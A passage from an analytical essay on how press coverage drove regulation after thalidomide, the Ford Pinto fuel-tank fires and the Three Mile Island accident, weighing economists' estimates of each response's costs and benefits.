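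Mintz wrote that his story "transformed Capitol Hill". He was not a neutral judge, but others broadly agree. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited national shock, rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation, with getting the law passed. The introduction to a National Library of Medicine interview with Wilbur Cohen, who handled health legislation for the Kennedy administration, concludes that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, gave the reporting much of the credit in the Washington Post's obituary of Mintz, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025) reposted. The timing supports Carpenter, because the facts about the birth defects had moved almost nobody in April.

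Kefauver's staff acted like Kuran and Sunstein's "availability entrepreneurs." They had a bill to promote, and they supplied a true story, choosing the moment, the newspaper and the angle.

### What Congress passed

| Measure | Link to thalidomide | In the 1962 law? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | None, since it was an effective sedative | Yes |
| FDA supervision of drug trials, with patients' consent | Direct, because Merrell's tablets went out as an experiment | Yes |
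| No sale until the FDA approves | Close, because Kelsey had to act within 60 days | Yes |
| FDA control of prescription drug advertising | Slight | Yes |
| Review of drugs approved since 1938 | None | Yes |
| Compulsory licences after three years | None | No |
| No patents on variants that work no better | None | No |

The provisions on trials and approval would have reduced the harm in the United States or made a repeat less likely, but the requirement to prove effectiveness would not have. That requirement is more loosely connected to the thalidomide case. Kelsey had objected to poor evidence, and the new law demanded "adequate and well controlled investigations", which in practice came to mean randomised trials. But she had been able to reject poor evidence of safety under the old law.

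Britain, where thalidomide had been on sale, had no official safety review of drugs before they went on the market. It set up a committee to do this in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Britain's first response to the disaster was therefore to adopt roughly the protection that Americans had had since 1938. With that protection already in law, Congress turned to the pending drug bill.

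The coverage largely determined when Congress acted, and most of what it passed came from Kefauver's earlier work. His licensing and patent proposals did not pass. Mintz thought the industry found them far more repugnant than rules on safety and effectiveness, and alarm about birth defects gave the public little reason to fight for them. As a result, the law made drugs more expensive to develop, although the bill was meant to make them cheaper.

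### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman tried to measure that expense in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient never sold before, separately from other new products, which were mostly combinations of existing drugs.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 43.5 | 17 | 15.3 |
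| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The number of new drugs fell after 1962, but the law was not necessarily the cause, so Peltzman modeled how many would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs on the market, *N\**, which depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies fill and how much people spend on doctors. Each year companies close a fraction *k* of the gap between that target and the existing stock *N*, so the number of new drugs is *k*(*N\** − *N*). Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about two-thirds. The model explained 80 percent of the variation in those years and predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

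Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been any good. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, and it barely did. He concluded that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits from drugs that never arrived, and about $50 million more in higher prices because there was less competition. He estimated that it also saved them between $56 million and $139 million a year on useless drugs. The net effect, by his estimate, was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' drug spending. The paper left out the law's effect on unusually dangerous drugs, which Peltzman covered in a separate study and said increased the net loss.

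Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that the economist Milton Friedman publicised the results in a 1973 *Newsweek* column. Policymakers received such studies coldly, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site.

### Objections to the estimate

New chemical entities had already fallen from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman replied that his model accounted for nearly all of that drop and predicted a recovery. However, the model rests on 15 annual observations and has no variable for the state of science, so it attributes the effects of any other cause that appeared after 1962 to the law.

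Grabowski and his colleagues list several such causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, and safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and costly anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that the number of riskier new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years. If he was right, the disaster and its publicity would have caused some of the decline even without a new law.

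To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control. They divided the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered by its research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests an international cause, and they attributed the extra American fall, roughly a factor of two, to the law. Their regressions put the increase in the cost of a new drug at between 1.8 and 2.3 times. They treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules and its companies also sold in America, so the true effect could be larger. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962. Their figure is still more convincing than Peltzman's, because it allows for causes that both countries shared.

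Peltzman's case is weaker on useless drugs. To check his results, he used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to count drugs that had no proven effect or were less effective or more expensive than an existing alternative. These made up 16 of 80 new chemical entities (20 percent) from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 (under 10 percent) from 1964–70, but Peltzman did not consider the decline statistically reliable enough to accept.

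Peltzman also left combination products out of this calculation, although he acknowledged that the association had criticized them extensively. These products were hit hardest when the FDA reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. Wilkening writes that the review removed the vast majority of fixed-dose combination antibiotics, which put several antibiotics, or an antibiotic and a cold remedy, in one tablet. The law therefore cleared many doubtful medicines off the market, a benefit that his estimate largely misses.

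### Recent reassessments

Critics still cite Peltzman. In a 2024–25 article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects and has caused deaths ever since by keeping good drugs from being developed. They are right about proof of effectiveness, but most of the affected American babies in Swann's count were exposed through drug trials, which the law also regulated. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and criticises its reliance on animal tests, since thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice.

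Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2022) examines more recent regulatory changes. After the FDA lowered barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that these gains outweighed the loss of innovation. He also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Both results support Peltzman's view that delay does substantial harm. However, the vaccine makers still ran large controlled trials, so the second result supports faster review more than it supports dropping the requirement to prove effectiveness.

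The law did eventually affect prices, in ways Kefauver had not planned. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, trace the generic drug industry to the review of older drugs. Once the FDA had found a drug effective, it saw little point in making every copier repeat the trials, so in 1969 it created a shorter application for copies of these drugs. Long trials also used up years of patent protection on new drugs. In 1984 Congress extended the shorter route to copies of newer drugs and, in exchange, gave companies back part of the patent time they had lost.

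## The Ford Pinto, 1977–1978: a magazine's death count and a recall

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that went on sale in the United States in 1970. In August 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published an estimate that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos after crashes that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had declined to investigate the car in 1974 but now opened an investigation, which documented 27 deaths. In June 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. The recall dealt with the fault that the magazine had described, unlike the law that coverage of thalidomide had helped pass, which only partly matched that disaster. But the recall did not cover other small cars with much the same weakness.

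### A tank behind the axle

Small American cars of the time usually had the fuel tank between the rear axle and the bumper. The Pinto had less room than usual for the rear to crumple, little reinforcement there and a mostly decorative bumper. *Pinto Madness*, Mark Dowie's 1977 article in *Mother Jones*, described what happened when another car hit a Pinto from behind at more than about 30 miles an hour. The rear folded up and pushed the tank forward against the differential housing, the bulge in the middle of the axle, where four protruding bolts could cut the tank open. The collapse could also tear away the filler pipe. Fuel then ran onto the road, vapour got into the cabin, and a spark from scraping metal was enough to start a fire. At about 40 miles an hour the doors were also likely to jam.

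Dowie had obtained records of Ford's crash tests. In eleven tests before production, at an average of 31 miles an hour, only three cars kept their tanks intact, and engineers had modified all three. One had a one-pound, one-dollar plastic baffle between the tank and the axle housing. Another had a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper, and the third had a rubber bladder inside the tank. Ford put the Pinto on sale without any of these changes.

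Dowie blamed the schedule and the price. Ford developed the car in about 25 months instead of the usual 43, so the company was already building the factory tools when the tests showed the problem. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the project, wanted the car to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford's Capri had its tank above the axle, but that position took up luggage space and did not work in a hatchback or station wagon.

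### Five hundred deaths

Dowie attributed his figure of 500 deaths to "conservative estimates" and added that it could be as high as 900, but did not explain how either number was reached. His own article gives some reason for doubt. He reported that more than 3,000 Americans a year burned to death in cars. The law professor Gary Schwartz noted in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that only about 15 percent of fatal fire crashes were rear-end collisions, which would make about 450 deaths a year in cars of every make. Five hundred Pinto deaths in seven years would be about 70 a year, or nearly a sixth of that total, but Pintos were only 1.9 percent of the cars on the road in the mid-1970s.

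In Dowie's main example, a woman's Pinto stalled on a highway, and the crash that followed killed her and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger. He changed their names, but the details closely match a California crash that led to the best-known Pinto lawsuit. He put the impact speed at 28 miles an hour, while estimates in the lawsuit ranged from 30 to 50.

Much of Dowie's material came from people already in conflict with Ford. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, gave him information it had received from lawyers suing the company, and the lawyers in the California case supplied an internal memo. The magazine also printed a coupon for readers to mail to NHTSA. The lawyers and campaigners resemble Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs, and the lawyers also stood to gain financially. Dowie conceded that Ford was not "a lone sinner" and that most cars probably had hazards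 their makers knew about, but he called the Pinto the worst case.

### The $11 memo

The most damaging part of the article was about a Ford cost-benefit analysis, *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*. Mother Jones (1977) printed the analysis's main table, which compares the yearly value of preventing fires with the cost of a design change.

| | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
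|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The cost was nearly three times the benefit, so Ford argued against the change. Dowie disputed Ford's assumption that car fires injured as many people as they killed, citing a burn specialist who told him they injured about ten for every one killed. With 1,800 burns at $67,000 each, the benefit rises to about $158 million and exceeds the cost. The specialist's ratio may include less serious burns than Ford was counting, but the result depended heavily on this assumption. Valuing a life at more than about $690,000 would also reverse the result. Ford's value of $200,000 came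 from NHTSA, which had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972, though Dowie wrote that the industry had pressed the agency to produce one.

The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions or the Pinto in particular. The table's heading refers to a static rollover test, in which engineers turn a car over and measure how much fuel leaks out. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's American sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. Ford wrote the memo in 1973 for NHTSA, to argue against a proposed rule, so the dollar values represented losses to society, not the lawsuits Ford expected to face. The Pinto had already been on sale for three years, so the memo cannot have influenced the car's original design.

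Dowie reported part of this. He described the memo as an attachment to a letter Ford sent to the government, and the magazine printed the table with its rollover heading. But he also wrote that the $11 change would have protected tanks in rear-end collisions, and his opening summary said Ford had waited eight years because an internal analysis "said it wasn't profitable" to act sooner. Many people remember only that claim. The essayist Gaynell Gavin, for example, describes the memo as a calculation that letting people burn and settling their lawsuits would cost less than fixing the tanks. Schwartz objected that critics had given the document "an operational significance that it never possessed". The memo is good evidence of how Ford lobbied against safety rules, but not of how it designed the Pinto.

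### From no action to a recall

The Center for Auto Safety had asked NHTSA for a recall in April 1974, citing lawyers' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries. The agency found too little evidence to open an investigation. On 10 August 1977 Dowie held a press conference in Washington with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Nader and the Center resubmitted the request. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, point out that Dowie had also accused the agency of giving in to the industry, so the public was now scrutinizing the regulator as well as the car.

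In May 1978 NHTSA concluded that the fuel systems of Pintos from 1971 to 1976 were defective. It had found 27 deaths between 1970 and mid-1977 in rear-end crashes that caused a fire. The Center for Auto Safety later summarised the same report as listing 38 fire crashes and 26 deaths from fire. Dowie's lowest figure was more than 18 times NHTSA's count of 27. NHTSA did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived without the fire, so the number that fits Dowie's definition could be smaller, although investigators may have missed some crashes.

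The agency's crash test was unusually severe. According to Lee and Ermann, engineers used a large, heavy car instead of the standard moving barrier, and weighted its nose so that it would slide under the Pinto and hit the tank. They left the headlights on as a possible source of ignition. They also filled the tank with petrol, though tanks were normally filled only partly, with a fluid that does not burn easily. Most small cars of the period would have failed at 35 miles an hour. When an interviewer later asked an agency engineer why only the Pinto had to be recalled, he replied that having friends who "get away with shoplifting" was no excuse.

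Ford announced the recall on 9 June, days before NHTSA was due to issue a formal order. It covered 1.5 million Pintos and nearly identical Mercury Bobcats. Stuart (1978) noted in the New York Times that Ford had spent months vigorously defending the cars. The company still denied that they were unreasonably dangerous and said it was acting to "end public concern". It could have fought the order at a public hearing, perhaps for a year or more, but the publicity might have hurt it even if it had won.

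Dealers fitted a plastic shield in front of the tank, a longer filler pipe and a better seal. The shield worked much like the one-dollar baffle that had succeeded in a test before the car went on sale. Dowie had expected Ford to leave the older cars as they were, and without his article Ford might well have done so.

### Two trials

The jury in the California lawsuit *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* reached its verdict in February 1978, after the article and before the recall. Another car had hit Lily Gray's stalled 1972 Pinto from behind, killing her and severely burning her passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded about $3 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, the largest award an American jury had made in such a case. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981. Schwartz agreed that Ford was liable but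 found the punitive award hard to justify.

On 10 August 1978, two months after Ford announced the recall, a van struck a 1973 Pinto in Indiana and killed three teenage girls. Ford did not send the family a recall notice until 1979. A grand jury charged the company with reckless homicide, the first time an American corporation had faced a homicide charge over a defective product. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that "a steady release of publicity adverse to Ford" had preceded the trial, and the court moved it about fifty miles because of the risk of local prejudice. The maximum fine was $30,000, but Ford spent about $1 million on its defence, while the prosecutor had about $20,000 and the help of volunteers.

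Ford's lawyers argued that the Pinto was ordinary. They showed films in which vans hit a Chevrolet Vega, an AMC Gremlin, a Dodge Colt, a Toyota Corolla and a much larger Chevrolet Impala, and did similar damage. A former head of NHTSA testified that the Pinto was no more or less safe than other cars in its class. Byron Bloch, a safety consultant who had told Dowie that the Pinto was "almost designed to blow up", testified for the prosecution. Under cross-examination he said its bumper was about as good as those of the Gremlin, Vega and Colt, and added, "I would say they were all bad."

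The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. Prosecutors had to prove a crime, which is much harder than proving a defective design, so the two juries did not necessarily disagree about the car.

### The Pinto and its rivals

Schwartz compared death rates for small cars in the mid-1970s and found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as the Gremlin, the Vega and the Datsun 510, and clearly safer than the Corolla, the Volkswagen Beetle and the smaller Datsun 1200/210. Pintos were 1.9 percent of all cars and were involved in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents with fire. The Pinto was somewhat worse than the average small car only in deaths from rear-end collisions with fire. Schwartz accepted that this mattered legally but rejected the description of the car as a "firetrap".

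A car could be worse than average in rear-end fires and still have an ordinary death rate, because such fires were rare. About 4 percent of fatal accidents involved fire, and 15 percent of those were rear-end collisions, so rear-end fires occurred in about 0.6 percent of fatal accidents. Even a car with twice the usual rate of them would have had an overall death rate less than 1 percent higher. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) summarises the writer Malcolm Gladwell's argument that the public pays attention to the wrong things. Gladwell cites a study estimating that cuts to Oregon's highway patrol led to 2,302 extra deaths between 1979 and 2005. That is more than 80 a year in one state, compared with 27 Pinto deaths nationwide in about seven years. The comparison supports hiring more traffic police, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a one-dollar part.

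Evidence that other cars had the same problem was public four years before Dowie's article. In May 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published tests in which it drove cars into the backs of six parked 1973 models at 36 to 40 miles an hour. The Pinto, Vega, Ambassador, Plymouth Fury, Opel and Toyota Corona all leaked fuel. The Pinto's axle housing tore its tank, which lost more than a quart a minute, and the Vega's shock absorber bracket punctured its tank. Dowie cited crash tests by the same institute but did not mention that other makes had leaked.

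Heavy coverage of one defect can hide others, both in the same model and in other cars. Lee and Ermann note that a Pinto transmission fault, which led to collisions after cars stalled, also accounted for 27 deaths, but few people remember it. Decades later, the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to act on the 1993–2004 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and counted 64 deaths in crashes where fire did the most harm, compared with 26 in the Pinto report. The Jeep count covers more years, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how many of each car were on the road, so it does not show that the Jeep was more dangerous. Still, the Pinto remains the standard example of a car that catches fire. Audi in 1986 and Toyota in 2009–2010 also became known for a single defect, and in both cases complaints followed the news coverage.

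### How Ford's engineers saw the risk

The Ford engineers in Dowie's article, most of them anonymous, described a company where raising safety problems could end a career. One told him that anyone who had taken the tank problem to Iacocca would have been fired. Dowie also reported that an engineer named Lou Tubben arranged a presentation on safer tanks, and only his boss came.

Lee and Ermann, working from original documents and later interviews, argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. The Pinto resulted from departments following their usual routines. The engineers disliked the crash results but thought them inconclusive, and they distrusted untried solutions such as the rubber bladder. There was no federal standard for rear impacts. Ford's internal standard matched what the Society of Automotive Engineers, a government purchasing agency and NHTSA had recommended,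 so the office that handled recalls had grounds to consider the car safe. Dennis Gioia, who worked there, remembered only a few reports of Pintos "lighting up" after very slow collisions. The office reviewed the evidence twice and found no reason to act.

This account explains better than Dowie's how a dangerous design could get through without anyone weighing lives against profits. But it relies partly on the memories of people who had reason to see their own conduct favorably, and it does not change the test results. Ford knew before the car went on sale that tanks ruptured at moderate speeds and that a cheap part could prevent it.

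### Where the criticism holds

Dowie got the death count wrong and misread the memo, but he described the defect correctly, and the recall fixed it. His charge that Ford delayed regulation also has some merit. NHTSA proposed a fuel safety rule, Standard 301, in 1968. By his account, Ford argued first that car fires were rare, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and then that the impact killed people before the fire did. Each argument led to new government studies, and cars did not have to meet the rear-impact requirement until the 1977 model year.

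Standard 301 applied to every manufacturer and was already in force when the article appeared, so the coverage did not produce it. Its benefits were also less certain than Dowie assumed. He cited a study predicting that it could prevent 40 percent of deaths in fuel fires. An early federal evaluation estimated that the standard saved 400 lives a year, at a cost of about $8.50 a car, but a later one found fewer fires and no effect on deaths. The later evaluators cautioned that crash records could not separate deaths caused by fire from deaths caused by the impact.

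## Three Mile Island, 1979: a small radiation release and a lasting change in nuclear power

One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted on 28 March 1979 and released a small amount of radiation. Nobody died, and for five days reporters wrote about what might happen next, whereas reporters on the Pinto had written about people who were already dead. The rules that followed dealt with the causes that investigators found, and American plants became safer. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident, though many people blame it for ending nuclear construction in the United States.

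### A stuck valve and a misleading light

The fuel in a reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so water has to keep flowing over it. At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam but then stuck open.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* how the instruments misled the operators. A light indicated that the valve was closed while cooling water was pouring out of it. No gauge measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on one in a connected tank, which read high. Fearing that the system would overfill, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and about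 half of it melted, though engineers did not learn how much until they got cameras and probes inside years later.

The building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural background radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. Someone who stayed at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. On the usual assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, the exposure would cause about one extra fatal cancer among those 2 million people. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh found negligible effects on physical health. The epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed the Columbia data in 1997 and argued that cancer had increased downwind, but the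 Columbia researchers rejected his interpretation, which would require much larger releases than anyone measured.

Much the same accident had nearly happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The core survived because one of them noticed the leak after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn other plants, but their memos stalled. Almost nobody outside the industry heard about the incident, and it changed very little.

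### Five days of news

The film *The China Syndrome* opened twelve days before the accident. In it, a television crew witnesses a near-meltdown and the plant's owners try to hide it. Operators misread the water level because of a faulty gauge, and a physicist says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Anyone who had seen the film already had a vivid example of a nuclear accident in mind when the news broke.

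The plant's owner played down the accident on the first day. On Friday 30 March, officials at NRC headquarters recommended an evacuation after they mistook a radiation reading from directly above a vent for one taken away from the plant. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, did not order a general evacuation but advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, far more than his advice covered. The NRC later said reports about evacuation had conflicted because the press was hearing from many sources while knowledge of the accident was changing rapidly.

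Hydrogen had also collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. NRC officials feared that radiation was splitting the water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which would make it explosive. On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble might blow up. The officials were wrong about the chemistry, because the water already contained so much hydrogen that any free oxygen recombined with it. According to an older version of the NRC backgrounder, the crisis ended on Sunday 1 April, when experts established that the bubble could not burn or explode. President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, toured the plant that day.

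Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission found no systematic cover-up, but it held officials responsible for much of the confusion. It said that later in the week the NRC was "the source of exaggerated stories" and criticised the agency for being slow to confirm the good news about the bubble. Some of the people who briefed reporters did not understand the plant, and those who did spoke in jargon.

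The commission criticized the press less harshly. It judged the amount of coverage justified and found that most outlets tried to be balanced, with "a few notable examples of irresponsible reporting" and some sensational pictures. Its task force on public information classified statements about the state of the plant in newscasts, wire stories and newspapers, and found more that were reassuring than alarming. But few reporters had the training to explain radiation, and many stories about the releases were too garbled to be useful.

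Counting statements is a poor way to measure tone, since one frightening sentence can outweigh several calm ones. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) quotes a newscast in which Walter Cronkite of CBS, then perhaps the most trusted journalist in the country, told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". His warning was reasonable while nobody knew the condition of the core. Overall, the coverage overstated the radiation and understated the damage to the reactor. The commission concluded that the main health effect was mental distress, most of it short-lived.

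### Rules that matched the accident

The commission reported in October 1979, before the NRC had settled most of its new requirements, so the agency did not have to guess at the cause, as officials did when they wrote the 1996 airport security measures. Plants had to improve their instruments, relief valves and backup water supplies, retrain their operators, and report significant events to the NRC immediately. The agency also opened an operations centre staffed day and night. At least two NRC inspectors now work full time at every plant, and utilities practise emergency plans several times a year, sometimes with state and local officials.

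One of these requirements, evacuation planning, was a response to the confusion of March 1979, and it gave local opponents of New York's Shoreham plant something close to a veto. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant in the 1980s at a cost of nearly $6 billion. The county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan because they said nobody could clear the area safely, and the plant never sold power commercially.

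The industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit and score each plant about every two years, and the industry's insurer considers the scores when setting premiums. Companies accept this scrutiny partly because an accident at one plant would damage them all. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes, which had not happened after the Davis-Besse incident. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes operators franker but prevents outsiders from checking its judgements.

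Several measures suggest that the plants improved. By the industry's count, significant safety events fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997. Poberejsky and Gex note that the average reactor produced around 60 percent of its maximum output until 1985 and 90 percent by 2000. Output measures reliability rather than safety, but operators have fewer emergencies to mishandle when a plant seldom breaks down. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not detectably worsen after electricity deregulation gave owners a stronger motive to keep reactors running. Serious lapses still occurred. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

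Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the publicity. A partial meltdown would have led to an investigation even without a hit film, but the contrast with the unnoticed valve failure of 1977 suggests that public attention mattered.

### Did the accident stop nuclear building?

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for only about a year after the accident. In February 1980 it allowed the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run tests at low power, and in August it gave a full-power licence to a reactor at North Anna in Virginia. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. Poberejsky and Gex write that the agency issued no licences for new plants for 30 years, but this is true only of plants not yet under construction in 1979. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) shows that the number of working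 American reactors kept rising steeply after the accident and reached 90 by 1985.

Those reactors came from earlier orders. American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly since the oil crisis, and borrowing had become expensive.

Construction costs were also rising long before the accident. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compares reactors' costs adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. Among the 48 American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs nearly tripled, rising by about 23 percent a year. Among the 51 still under construction in March 1979, costs rose by 5 to 10 percent a year from a much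 higher starting point. Because the measure excludes interest, it understates the full cost of projects that took a decade or more, and the accident lengthened many of them. Makarin and colleagues cite the study as finding that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes to existing designs all raised costs.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced 72 percent of the increase in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, rather than to equipment and materials. Local politics may have contributed too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links signs of pro-environmental politics in a state to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is consistent with opponents causing expensive delays, but does not prove that they did.

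Poberejsky and Gex make the strongest case for blaming the accident. To estimate what would have happened without it, they combined data from other countries into a "synthetic" United States, weighted to track the real one before 1979. They conclude that the country would now have about 200 more reactors, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They acknowledge earlier research showing that 40 percent of cancellations came before the accident, but point out that between 1980 and 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before.

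The cancellations are better evidence of the accident's effect than the 200 missing reactors. A plant takes about ten years to build, so the collapse in orders after 1974 would have caused a shortage of new reactors in the 1980s with or without an accident, but the synthetic comparison attributes that shortage to Three Mile Island. The estimate of deaths also assumes that American reactors would have become about three times as powerful, which is speculative. Even the cancellations have other plausible causes, since interest rates peaked in the early 1980s. The accident probably ended some troubled projects and made others costlier, and it gave utilities another reason not to order more reactors.

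### Coal smoke in the Tennessee Valley

When a reactor closes, something else has to generate the electricity. If that is coal, the result can be a risk trade-off like the one on the Eastland. Severnini (2014) studied a case at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*. *Nature Energy* published the final version in 2017.

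TVA shut its three Browns Ferry reactors in March 1985 and its two Sequoyah reactors that August. Severnini found that TVA's coal plants replaced almost all the lost output. Some plants increased production much more than others, so he grouped the surrounding counties by the size of the increase. He compared births there in the 18 months before and after the shutdown with births in counties where the coal plants' output had hardly changed. In the most affected group, airborne particles rose from between 40 and 50 micrograms per cubic metre to between 50 and 60, still below the legal limit of 75. Where levels passed 50, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams. Severnini found no statistically significant effect below 50. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* gives the drop in the published version as 5.4 percent.

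The comparison is good because babies in both sets of counties were exposed to the same national trends, and TVA had not planned the shutdown. But the effect is surprisingly large for a rise of about 10 micrograms, given that mothers who smoke throughout pregnancy typically have babies about 200 grams lighter. The apparent safe level of 50 also depends largely on one group of counties, which may have differed in other ways. In addition, the coal plants were replacing hydroelectric power lost to a drought as well as power from the reactors.

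The shutdowns are harder to attribute to alarm over Three Mile Island. Severnini correctly argues that the accident led the NRC to inspect nuclear plants far more strictly than coal plants were inspected. But the shutdowns came six years after the accident, and his own account gives good reasons for closing these particular reactors. Inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and a contractor had concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. Keeping the reactors open would have spared some babies the coal smoke but exposed the region to a danger that Severnini does not measure. Limiting pollution from the coal plants that replaced them would have been a better remedy.

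### After Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was a much worse accident. Radioactive material escaped for about nine days and spread across Europe. The Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell local residents. Afterward, governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and engineers corrected dangerous features of the remaining reactors of the same type.

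Makarin and colleagues estimate how many years of life were lost because countries built fewer reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They compared the growth in the number of reactors in 34 countries before and after 1986, and found that the average country added about 0.3 fewer a year afterwards. Over 38 years that comes to 389 fewer reactors, nearly all in democracies. They then used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to see how the air in the nearest city changed when a nuclear plant opened. After converting the change into fine particles and then into life expectancy, they estimated that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying that by the 389 reactors gives 318 million lost years worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States.

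They warn that the total "should not be interpreted literally", partly because the pollution data start 15 years after Chernobyl. A bigger problem is that every country experienced the accident, so there is no comparison group, and the method attributes to Chernobyl everything else that has slowed construction since 1986. The American share is especially doubtful, because utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978 and growth was bound to stop once they finished the old projects. The calculation also multiplies a count of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, even though many plants have several reactors. The true figure could be many times smaller and still be large. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as only one of several obstacles.

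To study coverage, the paper's researchers collected the three biggest dailies in each American state for the six months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to sort articles by their attitude to nuclear power. Newspapers that had carried twice as much fossil fuel advertising, relative to other large companies' advertising, increased their number of anti-nuclear articles by about 20 percent more after the accident. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, so the pattern may reflect editors' existing loyalties. It could also reflect readers in coal and oil regions who already disliked nuclear power. The companies did give more to congressional candidates, and the recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power.

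### Germany after Fukushima

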